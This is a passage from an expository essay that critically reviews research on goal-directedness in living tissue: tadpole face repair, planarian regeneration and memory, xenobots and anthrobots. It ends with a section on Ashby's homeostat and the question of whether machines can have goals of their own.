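In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues checked whether the repair works for other kinds of damage. They deformed embryos in four ways, then stained and scored the head cartilage in tadpoles at stages 45 and 49 on the standard scale of frog development.

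| Treatment | Known effect | Cartilage at stage 45 | Cartilage at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Blocks dopamine receptors | Over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Ethanol | Interferes with vitamin A | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| Silencing of the gene *xMLTK* | Hinders the formation of cartilage | About 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| ICI 118,551 | Acts on a receptor for adrenaline | At least 90% severely malformed | At least 90% severely malformed |
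| None (controls) | | At most 10% malformed | At most 10% malformed |

They also measured the positions of features. In the thioridazine group, the angle between the nostrils and the midline began more than 10 degrees from normal and ended less than 3 degrees from it. The corners of the mouth became statistically indistinguishable from those of healthy tadpoles. Even the healthy tadpoles became more alike over the same period, as one would expect if the tissue were correcting towards a standard shape.

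However, the tadpoles could not correct every defect. ICI 118,551 left many of them without some pieces of cartilage, which they never grew. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared thioridazine with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*. The tadpoles mostly corrected the defects from thioridazine, but those from ivermectin persisted or grew worse. Eyes that had looked normal at stage 45 were misshapen by stage 49, and one of the lower-jaw cartilages became more abnormal in every ivermectin-treated tadpole. If the tissue has a target face, ivermectin must damage either the target or the means of reaching it, but nobody knows which.

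The rival explanation is that each part of the face has its own local growth controls, which usually bring it back towards its normal shape and position. Some of Pinet and colleagues' findings support this. A tadpole with two deformed eyes could repair one and not the other. A drug that mimics dopamine stopped the nostrils from moving back into place but not the eyes from regaining their shape, so a single controller for the whole face probably doesn't direct all of the repair. They also ruled out the thyroid hormone that drives metamorphosis, because tadpoles that couldn't make it still repaired themselves. The remodelling probably involves enzymes that break down the material between cells. But breaking down old tissue isn't enough, because the genes for two such enzymes also became more active in the tadpoles that failed to improve after ICI 118,551.

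The idea that tissues correct towards a target led to the prediction that tadpoles with different deformities would become more normal by different routes, and after three of the four treatments they did. A biologist who thought development just follows a fixed series of steps would not have expected this. But the idea doesn't predict which defects will persist, and nobody has yet used it to repair a face that would otherwise have stayed deformed. All three studies come from Tufts, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

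### Memories that survive a new head

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms with a true brain. A piece cut from one can regrow into a whole worm, so a severed tail has to grow a new brain. In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist James McConnell claimed that worms remembered their training after regrowing their heads, and that untrained worms could gain memories by eating trained ones. Other scientists disputed these claims, partly because people had to judge by eye whether a worm had responded.

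Shomrat and Levin (2013), in *An Automated Training Paradigm Reveals Long-term Memory in Planaria*, avoided the problem by having a machine train and track the worms. They fed worms in dishes with a rough, laser-etched floor until the worms were used to the dishes. A planarian in an unfamiliar dish usually explores before it eats, so they measured memory by how willing a worm was to eat a piece of liver instead of exploring, according to the Node, a website for developmental biologists. Trained worms stayed familiar with the dishes for at least 14 days, long enough to regrow a head.

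The experimenters then cut off the heads of trained worms and waited for new heads to grow. They gave the regrown worms a short reminder in the rough dish before testing them. Scientific American reported that these worms started feeding much sooner than controls that had gone through the same routine but had not explored the dish before losing their heads. Psychologists call this a savings test because it looks for faster relearning rather than immediate recall. Levin explained that the reminder was needed because a new brain shouldn't waste effort on an old memory until something shows that the memory is still relevant. He may be right, but a test that depends on a reminder is weaker evidence than unprompted recall would have been. According to Tufts Now's *Flatworms Lose Their Heads but Not Their Memories* (2013), Shomrat and Levin suggested that traces outside the brain are imprinted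 on the new one, though nobody has identified the mechanism.

In *Retention and Distribution of Dopamine-Dependent Reward Memory in Regenerating Planaria*, Samuel, Hakes and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result with a different task. Given a rough surface and a smooth one, fifteen untrained worms spent an average of 1,026 out of 1,800 seconds on the rough one. After 12 days of receiving sugar solution on the smooth surface, worms averaged 607 seconds on the rough one. The experimenters cut six trained worms in two and tested the pieces a week later, once they had regrown. Worms regrown from heads and from tails both preferred the smooth surface, but with only six of each, the result was barely statistically significant.

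This study has a problem with its control group, which consisted of worms trained with a drug that blocks dopamine. The drug had stopped almost all of them from learning the new preference. Samuel and colleagues write that most of these worms kept their natural preference for the rough surface after regrowing, but they also report statistical tests indicating that the same worms spent longer on the smooth one. If the tests are right, worms that had never learned the preference showed it anyway, and the evidence for memory largely disappears. The study also didn't include untrained worms that had regrown.

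In September 2026, Kelso, Snyder and Gershman reported in *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* that they could not reproduce the older research. They repeated a 1960s procedure for training worms to contract at a light that comes before an electric shock. In the original study, worms gave on average 1.4 more responses with each block of trials. The 12 worms that Kelso and colleagues trained showed no increase, and neither did 42 worms in a more modern version of the procedure. They tried two species, three wild populations of one of them, ultraviolet light and automated video analysis, without success. The human scoring was also unreliable. In trials of the older procedure where at least one of two observers saw a contraction, both saw one only 22 per cent of the time.

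This weakens the historical case for planarian memory, but it isn't a direct test of Shomrat and Levin's result, because Kelso and colleagues didn't use the rough-floor task or cut off any heads. They also don't conclude that planarians can't learn. To test the finding about regrown heads, an independent laboratory would need to repeat the same task with larger groups.

Even if the memory is real, it may be stored in nerve cells, because planarians have nerve cords running the length of the body. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a 2016 review, notes that fragments without a brain show no complex responses. A tail could therefore preserve a change in its nerves or gene activity without pursuing a goal. The experiment concerns where memories are stored and adds little to the case that tissues have goals.

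### Worms with two heads

A different set of planarian experiments supports that case better. The middle section of a planarian normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how researchers changed this by interfering with bioelectric signals. Every cell maintains a voltage across its membrane by controlling the flow of charged atoms. Gap junctions are channels that let current and small molecules pass between neighbouring cells. When researchers used a drug to briefly block the gap junctions in fragments of *Dugesia japonica*, the fragments grew a head at each end. When they cut the two-headed worms in plain water, long after the drug had gone, the pieces again grew two heads.

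Other treatments changed the voltage directly. Ivermectin opens chloride channels, which in a suitable solution reduces the voltage across planarian cells. This also produced worms with two heads, and a drug that increased the voltage produced worms with no head. These opposite results are good evidence that the voltage helps determine what grows.

In 2017 Fallon Durant and colleagues, in Levin's laboratory, found that a treated worm could look normal but regenerate abnormally when cut again. After a brief treatment, about a quarter of the fragments grew two heads and most of the rest looked normal. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in water, about a quarter of those pieces also grew two heads. The researchers could restore the usual pattern by correcting the voltage.

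Levin interprets results like this as a change of set point, like turning the dial on a thermostat. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares them with an effect known to deer farmers. If a deer injures an antler, the antlers it grows in later years may have an extra branch at the same place, even though the deer has shed the injured one. On this interpretation, the tissue stores a version of the shape it will build, which experience can change.

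The rival explanation is that the cells have a chemical switch that stays in its new position once flipped. Cells at each wound form either a head or a tail, and a set of signalling molecules called the Wnt pathway normally causes them to form a tail at the back. Silencing the gene for beta-catenin, a protein in that pathway, produces two-headed planarians without any electrical treatment. Voltage could work by flipping this switch, and feedback among the genes could then keep it flipped. A piece cut from a two-headed worm would grow two heads because both ends were already in the "head" state, and no cell would need to store a plan of the whole animal.

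*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that *Girardia dorotocephala* worms grew heads of various shapes after researchers cut off their original heads and briefly blocked their gap junctions. Some of the new heads resembled those of three other planarian species, although the worms' genes had not changed. Over several weeks the heads remodelled themselves into the normal shape. The treatment therefore only delayed the normal shape here, whereas it changed the final shape permanently in the earlier case. The researchers also reproduced the odd shapes with a computer model of cells and physical forces, which suggests that local interactions are enough to generate them.

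The language of goals has been most useful in this case. Thinking of the body plan as a set point gives researchers a reason to make one brief change and look for lasting effects, even in worms that seem unaffected. But thinking in terms of switches could have led to the same prediction, and the set point here may be just a switch with feedback. Control is also still limited, since the researchers could produce a certain proportion of two-headed worms but could not predict which fragments would become them.

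### How small goals might add up to large ones

Levin uses these experiments to explain how evolution could have produced bodies from single cells. A single cell keeps its acidity, energy supply and other conditions within limits, and he takes this to be the simplest kind of goal. When gap junctions connect cells, each receives signals that depend on its neighbours' states. The group can then measure and correct conditions that no single cell has, such as the length of a limb.

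A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a row of cells makes a substance that passes freely through the gap junctions and leaks out of any surface that isn't joined to a neighbour. The substance escapes less easily from the middle of a longer row, so its level there rises roughly with the square of the row's length. If the cells divide until that level reaches a threshold, the row will stop growing at a certain length. Cutting the row in half lowers the level and restarts growth, so the row corrects its length even though none of its cells can measure it.

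This is a closed loop in the cybernetic sense, made of ordinary chemistry. The example therefore supports both Levin's claim that groups can correct errors their members can't detect and the critics' claim that nothing beyond feedback is needed. DiFrisco and Gawne would presumably say, as they do of wound healing, that citing a goal would add nothing to the explanation. But a researcher who wanted a longer row would still need to know that the threshold sets the length, and that fact about the whole system is easy to miss in a list of its molecules.

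Real embryos offer some evidence of this kind of coordination. Levin cites the tubules of developing kidneys, which normally have about ten cells around their circumference. When experimenters make the cells much larger, single cells bend round to form tubules of the same diameter. He also describes embryos in which experimenters had disturbed the difference between left and right. Each side of the body took on a left or right identity at random, but all the cells on that side took on the same one. The kidney result is more impressive because the tissue reached the same size by a different method. For cells on one side to match, they need only a signal that spreads from neighbour to neighbour and strengthens itself, and the embryonic protein Nodal works this way.

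In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin applies the same idea to learning. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, its skin cells touch the lever and its gut cells receive the food, but no cell experiences both, so the memory that links the two belongs to the whole rat. This is uncontroversial for a rat, because its nervous system connects the two events. Levin's more original claim is that bioelectric signals among cells did this job, more slowly, before nervous systems evolved.

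### Cancer as a smaller goal

If communication makes cells work for the whole body, losing it should make them stop. In Levin's view, this happens in cancer. When a cell closes its gap junctions, it loses the signals that tied it to the rest of the tissue and goes back to dividing and moving wherever conditions are good, as its single-celled ancestors did. He stresses that a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one. Both look after themselves, but a healthy cell treats something much larger as itself. Similarly, a cell that left the made-up row above would leak nearly all of the substance and go on dividing.

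The theory predicts that changing the electrical communication between cells could start or stop cancer without any change in their genes. Levin reports that experiments on tadpoles have confirmed this. In tadpoles with no cancer mutations, lowering the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells spread through the body like melanoma. In any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells changed or none did. Raising the voltage of cells that carried human cancer genes prevented tumours the genes would normally have caused.

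Most cancer researchers explain tumours by mutation and selection among the body's own cells. A cell whose mutations let it divide faster leaves more descendants, which acquire further mutations. This process doesn't require cells to return to an ancient goal. The experiments show that mutations may be neither necessary nor sufficient for tumour-like behaviour in tadpoles, but they also fit a more modest view in which voltage is one of many signals that regulate growth. The all-or-none result fits this view too, because a chemical that spread through the whole animal and passed a threshold in only some tadpoles would produce the same pattern.

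Gap junctions also don't always hold cancer back. When breast and lung cancers spread to the brain, the tumour cells can form gap junctions with the brain's support cells and grow better because of them. The tumour cells are cooperating with their neighbours at the expense of the body, so more communication between cells doesn't always mean a larger goal.

Levin's reading adds a treatment strategy. If cancer cells are irreparably broken, doctors should kill them, but if they have lost contact with the body, it might be possible to reconnect them. In experiments several decades ago, embryonic surroundings made tumour cells behave normally again, which gives this idea some support. The strategy would be worth testing even if the talk of smaller selves were only a metaphor, and its success would not prove otherwise.

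### The cognitive light cone

A system's cognitive light cone is the extent, in space and time, of the states it can measure and works to bring about. Levin borrowed the term from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything the event could affect or could have been affected by, given that nothing travels faster than light. He uses it to compare the goals of very different systems. Levin draws the cone on a diagram with time on one axis and distance on the other, and illustrates it with a tick, a dog and a human. A bacterium would have an even smaller cone than the tick.

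| | How far back | How far ahead | How far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | A few seconds, through methylation | The current run | Its own surface, and the fraction of a millimetre it swims meanwhile |
| Dog | A long memory | Less than two weeks | Its surroundings, but not several miles off |
| Human being | About a century | Decades, or past the person's own death | The whole planet or further |

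The entries for the dog and the human follow Levin's estimates, and he presents the scheme as "semi-quantitative". It measures the size of a system's goals, not how skilfully the system pursues them. One body can contain many cones, because cells, organs and the whole animal may work towards different states at once. On this view, cells that join a tissue gain a larger cone, and cells that turn cancerous lose it.

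The time axis is ambiguous, though, because it could measure how long a system keeps pursuing a goal or how far ahead the goal lies. Levin says that the cells of a human body have a horizon of up to a hundred years, because they maintain the body for that long. But a thermostat that controls a room for forty years doesn't have a forty-year goal, since it only corrects the current temperature. A person who plants an oak for her grandchildren is acting now because of a state she wants decades later. Cells that repair a liver may only be correcting present damage repeatedly. To show that a tissue's goal lies far ahead, an experimenter would have to find the tissue acting now because of something that will matter much later.

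The light cone is useful for stating what changes when cells form a body, but researchers have not yet used it to make a quantitative prediction that an ordinary model of feedback could not. Levin intends it to apply to systems of any origin, including engineered and alien ones. The bacteria, slime moulds, frogs and flatworms described here support the thesis that goals occur at many scales, but because they all evolved, they leave open whether anything other than evolution can produce goals. Selection favoured the regrowth machinery that builds a two-headed planarian, although it never favoured that form. Xenobots, small living bodies that researchers make from frog cells, are a harder case because they have no ancestors with the same form.

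## Do newly made living bodies pursue goals that were never selected for?

A xenobot is a living body, usually about half a millimetre across, that researchers make from frog embryo cells. It can swim or crawl for a week or more without food. Its cells come from a long line of frogs and their ancestors, but no earlier xenobots competed to survive and breed. Levin therefore thinks xenobots can show what cells can do beyond what selection shaped them for. In *team builds first living robots*, a University of Vermont news article, he said the first xenobots were "100% frog DNA" but not frogs.

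Experiments on xenobots could test the claim that every goal not set by a mind is an adaptation. To refute it, a xenobot would need a goal that its cells did not already have through selection. Swimming in regular circles wouldn't be enough evidence of a goal, because a wind-up toy can do that. An experimenter would have to disturb the body, find that it corrected itself back to some end state, and then check that the cells' ancestors had not corrected towards the same state.

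### Bodies designed by a program

The first xenobots began as computer simulations. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to design a body that moves.

1. The program assembled random bodies from small blocks. Some blocks were passive, like skin, and others contracted, like heart muscle.
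2. It placed each body in a simulated world and measured how far it travelled in ten seconds.
3. It deleted the slower bodies, replaced them with randomly altered copies of the faster ones, and tested the new set. The researchers ran this whole process 100 times from different random starts.
4. The researchers kept the designs that still moved when they disturbed the timing of the contractions. They then rejected those they could not build, such as bodies with gaps so narrow that living tissue would close them.

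The first designs spent nearly half of each stride off the ground, which real frog tissue could not do. The researchers added water to the simulation and made the contractions less orderly, and the next designs were more realistic.

To build a body, the researchers took cells that would normally become skin from the top of very young frog embryos. They separated the cells, let them clump together in a dish, and carved the clump with fine forceps and a hot wire. For bodies meant to move, they sandwiched future heart muscle between two layers of future skin. They also stopped the skin from growing cilia, the tiny beating hairs that would otherwise have moved the body.

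Six xenobots built to one design generally moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, they travelled much less far, as the simulation had also predicted. This is good evidence that the body's shape and the position of its muscle produced the movement. It doesn't support the idea that the body was trying to get somewhere, because turning it over was a large disturbance and it didn't make up the lost distance. The heart muscle cells beat in time with one another, although the simulation had assumed they wouldn't, but heart cells evolved to do that.

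### Bodies that form by themselves

A simpler kind of xenobot is made without carving. Researchers cut out the same piece of embryo and leave it in weak salt water, where it heals into a ball within about an hour and grows cilia on its surface over the next few days. The ball contains around 3,000 cells, swims along a corkscrew path, and lives for 10 to 14 days on food stored in the egg.

Developmental biologists have studied this piece of tissue for decades as the "animal cap". In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), the four scientists behind the xenobots each give their view of the work. Douglas Blackiston, who built the bodies, accepts that others had already seen this tissue move, and he compares its cilia and muscle to wind-up toys. Sam Kriegman points out that young tadpoles glide about in the same way and at the same speed, so the ball's way of moving is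 not new, though its body may be.

Self-repair is the best candidate for error correction in xenobots. *A scalable pipeline* reported that they close cuts without help, and a later review, *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, describes an experiment in which researchers cut spherical xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound and its edges contracted. Within 15 minutes the wounds had closed and the bodies were round again. All the xenobots survived. The bodies returned to a definite state after being disturbed, as the cybernetic definition of a goal requires.

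Xenobot healing may not be goal-directed. A drop of oil also becomes round again after it is cut, because surface tension pulls it into a sphere, and Kriegman thinks that xenobot healing fits a model of sticky particles "blindly adhering" to one another. Even if the cells use feedback to close the wound, that goal was presumably selected for in frog embryos, whose skin also closes wounds.

Sculpted xenobots would allow a better test. Researchers can carve a ball into a C, and it keeps that shape for the rest of its life. This doesn't show error correction, because nothing has disturbed the shape. But if an experimenter cut off one arm of the C and the body grew it back instead of just healing over, it would be correcting towards a shape that no frog embryo has ever had.

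### Making copies from loose cells

Xenobots became famous for making more xenobots. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021), the researchers put 12 xenobots, which were self-forming balls of cells, in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells and left them overnight. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. The cells in each pile stuck together, and piles of at least about 50 cells developed over five days into smaller balls that could swim. The researchers moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they could make piles of their own. When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without parents, no offspring formed.

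The process soon stopped. In four of five trials the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation had fewer and smaller members than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim. Tripling the density of loose cells barely changed the size of the offspring.

The researchers then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a better parent shape. It started with 16 random shapes and scored each by how many generations a simulated group of parents with that shape produced. The best shape they could build was a C, which caught loose cells in its opening and pushed them along. In three trials, C-shaped parents led to two, three and four generations, although a fungal infection cut the first trial short.

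Each generation was smaller than the last. A system aiming to copy itself would have to correct that error, but neither shape of parent did. In earlier experiments, swimming xenobots had piled up artificial particles as a side effect of their movement, and the researchers got copies by replacing the particles with cells that stick together and grow cilia. The researchers also supplied the loose cells, moved the offspring to new dishes, and picked the 12 largest to be the next parents.

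The offspring also don't inherit their parents' shape. A C-shaped xenobot produces round offspring because piles of these cells become round. If a carved shape made one parent better at gathering cells, its offspring would not inherit that advantage, so natural selection could not build on it.

Kriegman and colleagues write that no other known animal or plant replicates by gathering loose cells. The round xenobots did it without any selection for it, so an ability can appear in a new body within days. But showing that the xenobots aim to copy themselves would take a further experiment, such as scattering the half-finished piles to see whether the xenobots rebuild them more than chance would predict.

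### Anthrobots and the gap in the nerve cells

Frog embryos are unusually good at rearranging themselves, so their cells might have been the only ones that could do this. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) made similar bodies, called anthrobots, from the airway lining of adult humans (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*). Each anthrobot starts as a single cell. In a gel, the cell multiplies over two weeks into a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. The researchers then dissolve the gel and move the balls to a liquid in a dish they can't stick to. Within about a week the cilia are on the outside, and many of the balls begin to swim.

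Anthrobots are between 30 and 500 micrometres wide, swim at 5 to 50 micrometres a second, and live for 45 to 60 days. About half of the 2,281 anthrobots that the researchers watched never moved. The rest mostly followed simple paths. An anthrobot that swam in circles during one 30-second period had a 92 per cent chance of doing so in the next. For swimming in a straight line, the chance was 80 per cent. Small, round anthrobots with an even coat of cilia tended to stay in place, probably because cilia pushing in all directions cancel each other out. Those that circled usually had their cilia bunched on one side.

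This behaviour is regular, and the position of the cilia seems to account for much of it. Xenobots also tend to keep circling once they have started, although frogs and humans are only distantly related. Gumuskaya and colleagues think this similarity suggests that general laws of form matter as well as genes. They may well be right, which would mean that some of what these bodies do comes from physics rather than from selection for that behaviour. However, a physical law can make lopsided balls swim in circles without giving them a goal.

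The most surprising result was that nerve cells filled gaps in damaged tissue beneath clumps of anthrobots. The researchers grew a flat layer of human nerve cells and scraped a channel through it. They let several anthrobots fuse into a larger clump, then placed it by hand so that it bridged the channel. In five of ten trials, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days, and each time nerve cells filled the gap beneath it. The new tissue was about as dense as the undamaged layer, while the rest of the channel remained much emptier. Agarose, a jelly made from seaweed, did not have this effect when the researchers laid a piece over a scratch.

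Nerve cells repaired the wound by growing, after people placed the anthrobots there. Something about the clump of anthrobots encouraged that growth, but Gumuskaya and colleagues don't yet know whether the effect was chemical, physical or both. The comparison with agarose doesn't show that the effect requires anthrobots, because agarose isn't living tissue. A lump of ordinary airway tissue, or of some other living cells, would be a more informative control. If anything here pursued a goal, it was more likely the nerve cells, and selection would have favoured nerve cells that grow towards one another.

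In other tests, single anthrobots travelled along scratches in the nerve layer. Those that turned a moderate amount followed the edge best. Those that turned very little barely touched it, and those that turned a lot skidded on the spot or veered away. A ball rolling along a kerb might show the same pattern. To test whether anthrobots seek damage, an experimenter could release them at equal distances from a scratched and an unscratched area and count how many end up in each. Gumuskaya and colleagues' open questions include whether anthrobots have preferences and whether they can learn.

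### Gene activity and a response to sound

*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* (Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compares gene activity in self-forming xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. It measures transcripts, the working copies that cells make of their genes. Of 28,009 transcripts, 1,962 were much more abundant in the xenobots and 5,053 were much less abundant.

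Most of this difference could arise because a xenobot consists of skin, so it lacks the transcripts of muscle and gut and has proportionally more of those from skin. Pai and colleagues therefore set aside the 5,053 transcripts whose levels had fallen. From the rest, they removed those known to be typical of embryonic skin cells, along with duplicates and transcripts they could not identify, which left 537. These included transcripts involved in movement, stress, immunity, and the sensing of sound and touch. The saltier water in which xenobots live does not explain the difference, because raising whole embryos in it noticeably changed the activity of only six genes.

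About 96 per cent of the genes that Pai and colleagues compared also varied more in activity among the xenobots than among the embryos. The researchers suggest that the cells may be trying different patterns of gene activity until they find one that suits their new situation. If so, the cells would be solving a problem whose answer they could not have inherited. But gene activity would also vary more if the cells had lost the signals that normally coordinate it. Following xenobots over time could help distinguish these explanations. If the cells are searching, their gene activity should settle once they find a pattern that works, and xenobots that settle sooner should do better.

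The unexpected transcripts for sensing sound led to the prediction that xenobots would respond to sound. When Pai and colleagues exposed xenobots to sound vibrations, the xenobots changed how they moved, and embryos of the same age did not. Two years earlier, Kriegman had written that xenobots had no known mechanism linking sensing to movement. They now appear to have at least one reaction to the outside world. This isn't yet evidence of a goal, because the change in movement would also have to bring the xenobot closer to some condition, such as quieter water.

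Researchers could also easily test whether the reaction fades when the sound is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, recommend starting with simple kinds of learning like this when studying a new living body. They described xenobots' learning capacity as unknown at the time, although xenobots had swum through mazes and circled specks of material.

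In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) found that Anthrobots can heal themselves and that their epigenetic age drops as they form. Epigenetic age is an estimate of how old cells are, based on chemical marks that build up on DNA. The healing is the same kind of error correction as in xenobots, and the same doubts apply to it. The drop in age alone doesn't show that the cells were aiming for a younger state. Showing that would require raising the age again and seeing it come back down.

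### Heads that can live in barium

Planarian flatworms offer a stronger case of error correction under conditions that their ancestors probably never met. In 2019 Maya Emmons-Bell and colleagues, in Levin's laboratory, kept worms in a solution of barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium out of cells, which overexcites nerve cells. The worms' heads quickly fell apart, but worms left in the barium grew new heads that could tolerate it.

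The researchers compared gene activity in the new heads with that in ordinary ones. Levin has emphasised how few genes differed in activity. He is puzzled by how the cells found the right few genes among many thousands, when the worms had no evolutionary experience of barium and too little time to try combinations at random. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) lists the ability of gene activity to adjust to "entirely novel physiological stressors" among the problem-solving abilities of cells.

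This is error correction towards an end state. The barium destroyed the head, and the worm regrew a working head whose cells functioned differently. The barium was a new obstacle, but selection had favoured the end state for a very long time, since a planarian without a head can't find food.

The obstacle may not have been entirely new to the cells either. Emmons-Bell and colleagues found that drugs blocking chloride or calcium channels let the original heads survive in barium, which suggests that overexcitation kills the cells. Planarian nerve cells must have been overexcited by other causes before, and cells that respond by adjusting their channels would not need a response specific to barium. If this explanation is right, the cells did not search through thousands of genes, because overexcitation already triggered changes in the few that help with it. Such a response would be expected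 to change only a small number of genes. A slow, wasteful but successful search could end with the same number, so researchers would need to see which genes changed along the way.

### What the makers think they have made

*Biological Robots* includes a table of how each of its four authors uses the main terms, and they disagree about what a xenobot is. The version below adds the views from their separate commentaries.

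| Researcher | What "xenobot" means | View of what the team has built |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Blackiston | Avoids the word as non-technical and prefers "biomachine" | Machines that run open-loop, and not organisms by any definition |
| Sam Kriegman | The same as "reconfigurable organism", a living system rearranged for a chosen purpose | Robots made entirely of living tissue, whose movement shows no guidance by the senses |
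| Josh Bongard | A set of paths through the stable forms that frog cells can settle into | Bodies with no clear line between the machine and its instructions |
| Michael Levin | A "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default when other embryonic cells aren't instructing them | Groups of cells with abilities and "agendas" of their own |

The disagreement affects whose goals these would be. If a xenobot is a machine that people designed for a purpose, any goal it has may only derive from theirs, but if it is what skin cells form on their own, the goal could be its own. Each description fits part of the evidence, since researchers carve the C-shaped bodies but the round ones form without carving.

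Blackiston and Kriegman have the better case on behaviour. Blackiston writes that the data do not support press reports of cognition in xenobots, and he took his name off several articles that misrepresented the findings. Kriegman admits that xenobots sometimes seem to "decide" to turn round or take an interest in an object, but he says that loose bundles of motors, which sense nothing, do the same when something tips them into a new position. The response to sound makes their case less clear-cut but does not refute it. Levin himself wrote in *Biological Robots* that nobody had yet made any claim about how much agency xenobots have.

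### Old parts in new bodies

The main objection to using these bodies as evidence is that their parts evolved. Frog skin cells already had cilia, stuck to their neighbours and closed wounds, and xenobots have kept these traits. Damiano, Fleres and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of minds in unusual materials, but in *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) they write that xenobots "inherit evolutionary legacies" that shape how they develop. DiFrisco and Gawne's answer about the insects that lay eggs on car bonnets also applies here, since xenobots show old behaviour in a new setting.

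A second objection is that selection did act on the sculpted bodies' form, inside a computer. The program kept C-shaped parents because their simulated versions gathered cells well. The selected-effects account explains a trait's function by its past success, so one could argue that, on this account, the opening of the C is for gathering cells. This objection doesn't apply to the round xenobots, which gathered cells before any program had selected for that ability, or to anthrobots, which no program designed.

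Levin replies to the first objection that there has "never been selection to form a functional xenobot". He agrees that biologists can explain what the cells do after it has been discovered, by cilia and adhesion proteins working in new ways. But he says nobody could have predicted it from the frog's genes, and he invites critics to publish predictions of what else such cells will do. He concludes that evolution produced a frog genome that can do more than make a frog.

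The reply is correct about form. Cells can build bodies that selection hasn't favoured, and xenobots and anthrobots are good evidence of that. The challenge to predict is also fair, but failing to predict something doesn't show that it has a goal, since people can't predict the exact path of a leaf in the wind either.

But Levin himself uses evolution to explain why cells cope so well with new situations. In *Darwin’s agential materials* he argues that body cells descend from free-living cells that needed many skills to survive. He also proposes that evolution, by passing on a compressed recipe instead of a finished plan, tends to produce "general-purpose problem-solving machines". If so, selection favoured the flexibility that made the xenobot possible, even though it never favoured the xenobot itself. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this and still hold that goals are adaptations.

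Levin could answer that "flexibility" is so broad that a selectionist can use it to explain any result. We can address this reasonable worry by looking at particular end states. So far, the clearest ones that these bodies have restored after a disturbance are closed skin in xenobots and a working head in planarians. Selection had already favoured both states in the animals the cells came from. The new element was the body for the xenobots and the danger for the planarians.

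The evidence therefore supports a modest claim, that evolved cells can form bodies that selection never favoured and some of them can reach familiar end states in conditions their ancestors didn't face. It is still possible that a new body can have a new goal. If a body carved into a C regrew a missing arm, that would be good evidence for this stronger claim, but it would not show that goals can arise without evolution, because the cells would still have evolved. Damiano and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by building simple agents from non-living chemicals, but so far they offer only a theoretical plan. Machines of metal and silicon already exist, and their parts don't descend from living cells.

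## Can a machine have goals of its own?

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because the person who set it wants the room at that temperature. This is a derived goal, meaning one that the thermostat has only because a maker or user wants it. A hungry fox looking for food has a goal of its own, because the goal doesn't depend on anyone else wanting the fox fed. Few people deny that machines can have goals in the cybernetic sense, as a thermostat does, but people disagree about whether any of those goals could be the machine's own. The disagreement goes back to the late 1940s, when the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that found its own way of staying stable.

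### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat in March 1948 at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, using bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. He wanted to explain how an animal could learn to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings if it was a machine in which each state followed strictly from the last. His example was a kitten that behaves chaotically near a fire at first and sensibly later. The homeostat could make a much simpler change of the same kind.

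1. The machine has four units. Each carries a magnet on a pivot, which can swing to either side of a central position.
2. Each unit sends the other three an electric current proportional to how far its magnet has swung. The currents turn the other magnets, whose movements change the currents in turn.
3. Every connection has a strength and a direction. With some settings, the magnets settle in the centre and return there if someone pushes them. With others, a small push grows until the magnets swing right over.
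4. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a rotating switch gives that unit new connections. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so there are 25⁴ or 390,625 combinations.
5. If the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch moves again. Once all the magnets stay within their limits, nothing triggers the switches, and the machine keeps the connections it has.

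*A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes this as a double feedback loop and gives an equation for the magnets. For one unit whose current acts on its own magnet, the equation comes down to

d²*x*/d*t*² = *a* × *x* − d*x*/d*t*

where *x* is the magnet's distance from the centre, *a* is the strength and direction of the connection, and the last term is drag. If *a* is negative, the current pushes the magnet back whenever it strays. If *a* is positive, the current pushes it further out. The inner loop changes *x*, and the outer loop replaces *a* with another random value whenever *x* passes the limit.

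Ashby tested a single unit by reversing its connection, which turned a negative *a* into a positive one. The magnet swung away, the switch moved one place, and the magnet came back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He also tried a disturbance he had not thought of while designing the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The old connections no longer kept the magnets stable, and the machine found others that did. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again, so the new connections had worked only with the fibre in place.

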